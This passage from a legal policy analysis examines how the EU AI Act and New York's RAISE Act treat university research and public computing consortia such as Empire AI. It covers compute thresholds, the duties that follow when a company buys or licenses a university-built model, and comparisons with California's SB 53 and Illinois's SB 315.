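The model is above the threshold for general-purpose AI models but far below the one for systemic risk. Because a company is involved, a regulator could easily decide that the project is a commercial activity. Someone would then have to provide the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The guidelines suggest that in a joint project this is usually the coordinator.

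Bizzaro and Napolitano warn that fine-tuning might make someone the provider of a new model, and write that the precise threshold is undefined. The guidelines give a rough threshold, under which an organisation that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning this model on 1 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.02 percent. Even above the threshold, the organisation's duties would cover only its own changes.

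When the company sells the result, its duties depend on the product. If it sells a customer-service chatbot, it has to make sure people are told that they are talking to AI. A tool for screening job applicants is high-risk even under the open-source rules.

| Step | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Train together | Nothing under the AI Act | Nothing under the AI Act |
| Post the weights | Copyright policy and data summary, if it coordinates | The same, if it coordinates |
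| Fine-tune | Nothing new | Nothing until release |
| Sell a chatbot | Nothing | Transparency, and perhaps duties for the model |
| Sell a hiring tool | Nothing | All the duties for high-risk systems, and perhaps those for the model |

Whether the company has duties for the model depends on who coordinated the original project. If the university did, the company is a different organisation making a small change, so it has no duties for the model as such. If the company did, the version it sells is a further stage of its own model, and because that version isn't free, the company probably has all four duties for it.

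Colonna's worry is therefore justified here, though on a small scale. By letting the university coordinate, the company can avoid some documentation and leave the university responsible for the original model. The company must still follow all the rules for a hiring tool, which matter more to the people the tool assesses.

The example also suggests that the fears about publishing are exaggerated for ordinary language models. At Olmo 3's price per operation, training this model would cost about $600,000, and a team that can raise that much can write a copyright policy and a data summary. The Apertus developers designed their data filters with the Act in mind.

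Even these duties would usually not apply to smaller experimental models. The largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train and each Deep Ignorance model about 3 × 10²², well under the threshold for general-purpose models. Wernick and Meding's argument matters most for researchers who publish working systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing or medicine.

### Guidance and enforcement so far

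The Commission knows that the exclusions are unclear. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*, a Commission notice from January 2026, reports that people affected by the Act had asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work, particularly in early medical research and the development of medical products. Wernick and Meding note that the Commission recognised the need for such guidelines in its Omnibus proposal, but mainly because of medical AI. In their ICML paper, they still ask the Commission to say when academic publication triggers the Act and whether research-only licences are valid.

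They also want universities to receive the concessions that the Act gives small companies. Meszaros and colleagues would add the condition that research with private partners meet transparency requirements. In the example above, this would let a regulator see from the start who was coordinating the work and what the company expected to get from it.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay gives researchers who publish such systems time to prepare, but they will also wait longer for a regulator or court to settle what the exclusions mean.

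The duties for general-purpose models are in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Apertus came out a month after that cutoff, so the grace period doesn't apply to it.

No regulator or court is known to have ruled on either research exclusion. Wernick and Meding think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement. They expect the uncertainty to affect researchers anyway, because university lawyers who can't tell whether a release is legally safe will tend to advise against it.

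## New York's exemption for universities

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require developers of very large AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The Act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, without that condition. Neither exemption matters much yet, because no known university model comes near the Act's size threshold. But lawmakers have removed a clause that would have made a company responsible for a frontier model it bought from a university.

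### Who has to do what

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

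Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and register with the state. New York has opened its registration portal, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In November 2026, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

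The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers also have legal duties, though the Act sets no fine for violating them.

### How the exemption changed

The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Baker McKenzie had calculated that the first version would take effect on 19 March, so it may have been in force for about a week.

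The table compares the final law with the bill of June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Which universities are exempt | Any accredited one | Accredited ones in New York State |
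| For what work | Academic research | Academic research on AI models |
| Empire AI | Not mentioned | Exempt for any work |
| Company that buys all rights to a model | Becomes the responsible developer | No such rule |

The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts a university only "to the extent" that it is engaging in academic research, so the exemption doesn't cover every use of a model the university has built. If Columbia University trained a frontier model for research and later sold access to it, the sales probably wouldn't be exempt. But the Act doesn't define academic research, so it is unclear how far the exemption covers projects that mix research and business.

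State universities may not need the exemption. The Act imposes duties on a "person", which it defines as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". The State University of New York (SUNY) could argue that it is part of the government and falls outside that definition, even when it isn't doing research.

The final version exempts only New York's own universities, whereas the June 2025 bill could also have exempted a Stanford model used in New York. Nonprofits that aren't colleges, such as EleutherAI and Ai2, were never exempt.

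### The exemption for Empire AI

Empire AI's founding members are the Flatiron Institute and six universities and university systems, including Cornell, Columbia and SUNY, according to Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium*. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the consortium as a not-for-profit corporation. It also sets up a state-owned research and computing facility, run by the consortium, at the University at Buffalo. The RAISE Act exempts the consortium and the facility, but this exemption doesn't extend to the consortium's members. The Flatiron Institute isn't a college, so it wouldn't be exempt if it trained its own frontier model.

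An early draft of the bill also exempted Empire AI. A coalition that included NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom objected in a letter to legislators (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*). The coalition asked why the state would exempt any models if they are inherently dangerous. It supports Empire AI and concludes that the law itself is unnecessary.

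A frontier model trained on Empire AI's computers would be as dangerous as one trained by a company, which is a reason to remove the exemption or limit it to research. Governor Kathy Hochul, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores all defended the law when Hochul signed it, but none of them explained why Empire AI should be exempt in their statements in her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

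### When a university hands its model to a company

Under the June 2025 bill, the buyer of a frontier model became the responsible developer in place of the seller if the seller transferred full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none of them. This rule applied to any seller but mattered most for universities, because without it a company could have let an exempt university train a model and then bought it without taking on any duties.

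The clause isn't in the final law. A large developer must renew its registration when ownership of a frontier model changes, but this doesn't turn a new owner into a developer. Neither version takes away a university's exemption if it later transfers its rights to a company, though the old clause put duties on the buyer. Some summaries, including one by the law firm Jones Walker, wrongly state that universities are exempt only if they never make such a transfer.

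Suppose a New York university does research that involves training a model above the threshold, and a company wants to sell that model. Under the old clause, the company would have become responsible for the model if it bought all the rights. Under the final law, a company that is already a frontier developer must publish a report before it releases any new frontier model, which would include one it bought. A company that has never trained a frontier model could apparently sell the university's model unchanged without having any obligations under the law.

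It is unclear whether that company would become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned the model first. The Act counts the original training along with later changes when it measures a model's compute, which suggests that the company would. But the Act also defines a frontier developer by how much computing "the person has used", and the university used nearly all of the computing.

An exclusive licence would have got around the old clause because, although only the company could sell the model, the university would still own it and so would not have given up all its rights. The final law has the same gap for a company with a licence as for one that buys the model. In both versions, the university itself might become responsible, because a commercial licence is hard to describe as academic research.

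Universities also transfer research to spin-out companies set up by their professors, often taking shares in the company and keeping the right to use the research. Keeping that right would have prevented the old clause from applying, but owning shares wouldn't, since shares in a company aren't rights in the model. Under the final law, a spin-out that continues training the model may well be a frontier developer, though it would probably have too little revenue to count as large. But if a private university controlled the spin-out, the Act would add the university's revenue to the spin-out's.

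The final law is stronger than the old clause when a company pays a university to train a model on the university's computers. The contract could give the company all the rights from the start, so the old clause, which covered later transfers, would not apply. The final law covers anyone who "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that orders and pays for the training would struggle to argue that only the university is responsible. It would have a better case if the university chose the project and the company only donated computing power, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion.

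The state's new AI office can write rules to implement the Act and could settle some of these questions, but it may not be able to give buyers duties that the legislature left out.

### What the exemption does in practice

Training Apertus used about a sixteenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and training all six K2 Horizon models used less than a tenth in total. At Olmo 3's price per operation, a training run at the threshold would cost about $250 million.

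Empire AI's Beta system is the most powerful academic research computer in the country, according to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*. But Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that the consortium has about $340 million in public funding and $160 million in private funding. One training run at the threshold would therefore cost about half of that funding, and researchers across the state share the consortium's computers.

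The exemption could be useful sooner for fine-tuning. If a company released the weights of a model above the threshold, a university group might fine-tune it and publish the result, as researchers have done with smaller models to study emergent misalignment. If the compute used in the original training counted towards the group's total, the group would be a frontier developer. A New York university would be exempt, but EleutherAI or a university in New Jersey might need legal advice.

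### How California and Illinois treat universities

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in September 2024. *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (Ryan, 2025) lists the academic exemption among the features that distinguish New York's bill from SB 1047 and seem designed to answer criticism of the California bill.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has no explicit exemption for universities, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) point out. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's final law.

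The revenue test would do little to protect a large university. The University of California's total funding for 2025–26 is $61.6 billion, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office. Even if only a small part of that counted as revenue, training a model above the threshold would make the university a large developer. It might still argue that a state university isn't a "person", a word that SB 53 doesn't define. For now, California's universities are free of these duties because their models are small.

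SB 1047 and SB 53 both included plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research that benefits the public. Under SB 53, a consortium would design the cluster, which the California Legislature wants to be part of the University of California if possible. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the plan takes effect only when the state funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the consortium can't be formed until that funding is provided. In California's list of required reports, the entry *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* shows nothing filed. SB 53's definitions don't exempt CalCompute the way New York exempts Empire AI.

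Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to those in California's law, but it adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It's unclear how SB 315 treats universities. The Paypers mentions no exemption for them, but it doesn't discuss their duties in any of the three states.

Congress could override much of this. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The bill would set national rules for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Stringer, 2026, *The Great American AI Act*). It would also give the NAIRR computing programme a permanent legal basis.

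### Exempting an institution or a purpose

New York's exemption for universities depends on both who does the work and why. The state's exemption for Empire AI depends only on who does it, while the EU's AI Act exempts research based on its purpose.

A rule based on institutions is simple to apply because it's easy to check whether a university is accredited. But a company may try to get the exemption by paying for a university laboratory, sharing staff with the university or running a project in its name. The rule also treats identical experiments differently. If Columbia and EleutherAI both fine-tuned the same frontier model for a safety study, only Columbia would be exempt.

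A rule based on purpose would treat them alike, but a company could then describe its product development as research without involving a university. The EU's exclusions raise the same worry.

New York's two conditions make it harder for a company to qualify by relabelling its own work, or for a private university to use its status to protect a commercial service. They are weaker when a company later takes over a model that a university really did build for research. Nobody has documented a case of a company using a university to avoid the RAISE Act, which is unsurprising because the Act's duties haven't begun.

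Universities will also help New York oversee AI companies. In November 2026, Hochul announced a research centre at Binghamton University, part of SUNY. Its 80 researchers will independently test AI systems, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The centre will use Empire AI's computers and help the state's AI office review companies' safety frameworks. Its work is a good argument for some kind of exemption, since testers may need to modify a model and shouldn't have to register as its developer. But the centre will need rules on conflicts of interest, because companies also pay for research at universities.

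New York could keep its exemption for research and make whoever first sells or releases a frontier model responsible for it, no matter who trained or owns it. This would cover full sales, exclusive licences and spin-outs. A university that posted a frontier model's weights online would also be responsible. That seems fair, because a model of this size that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous coming from a university.
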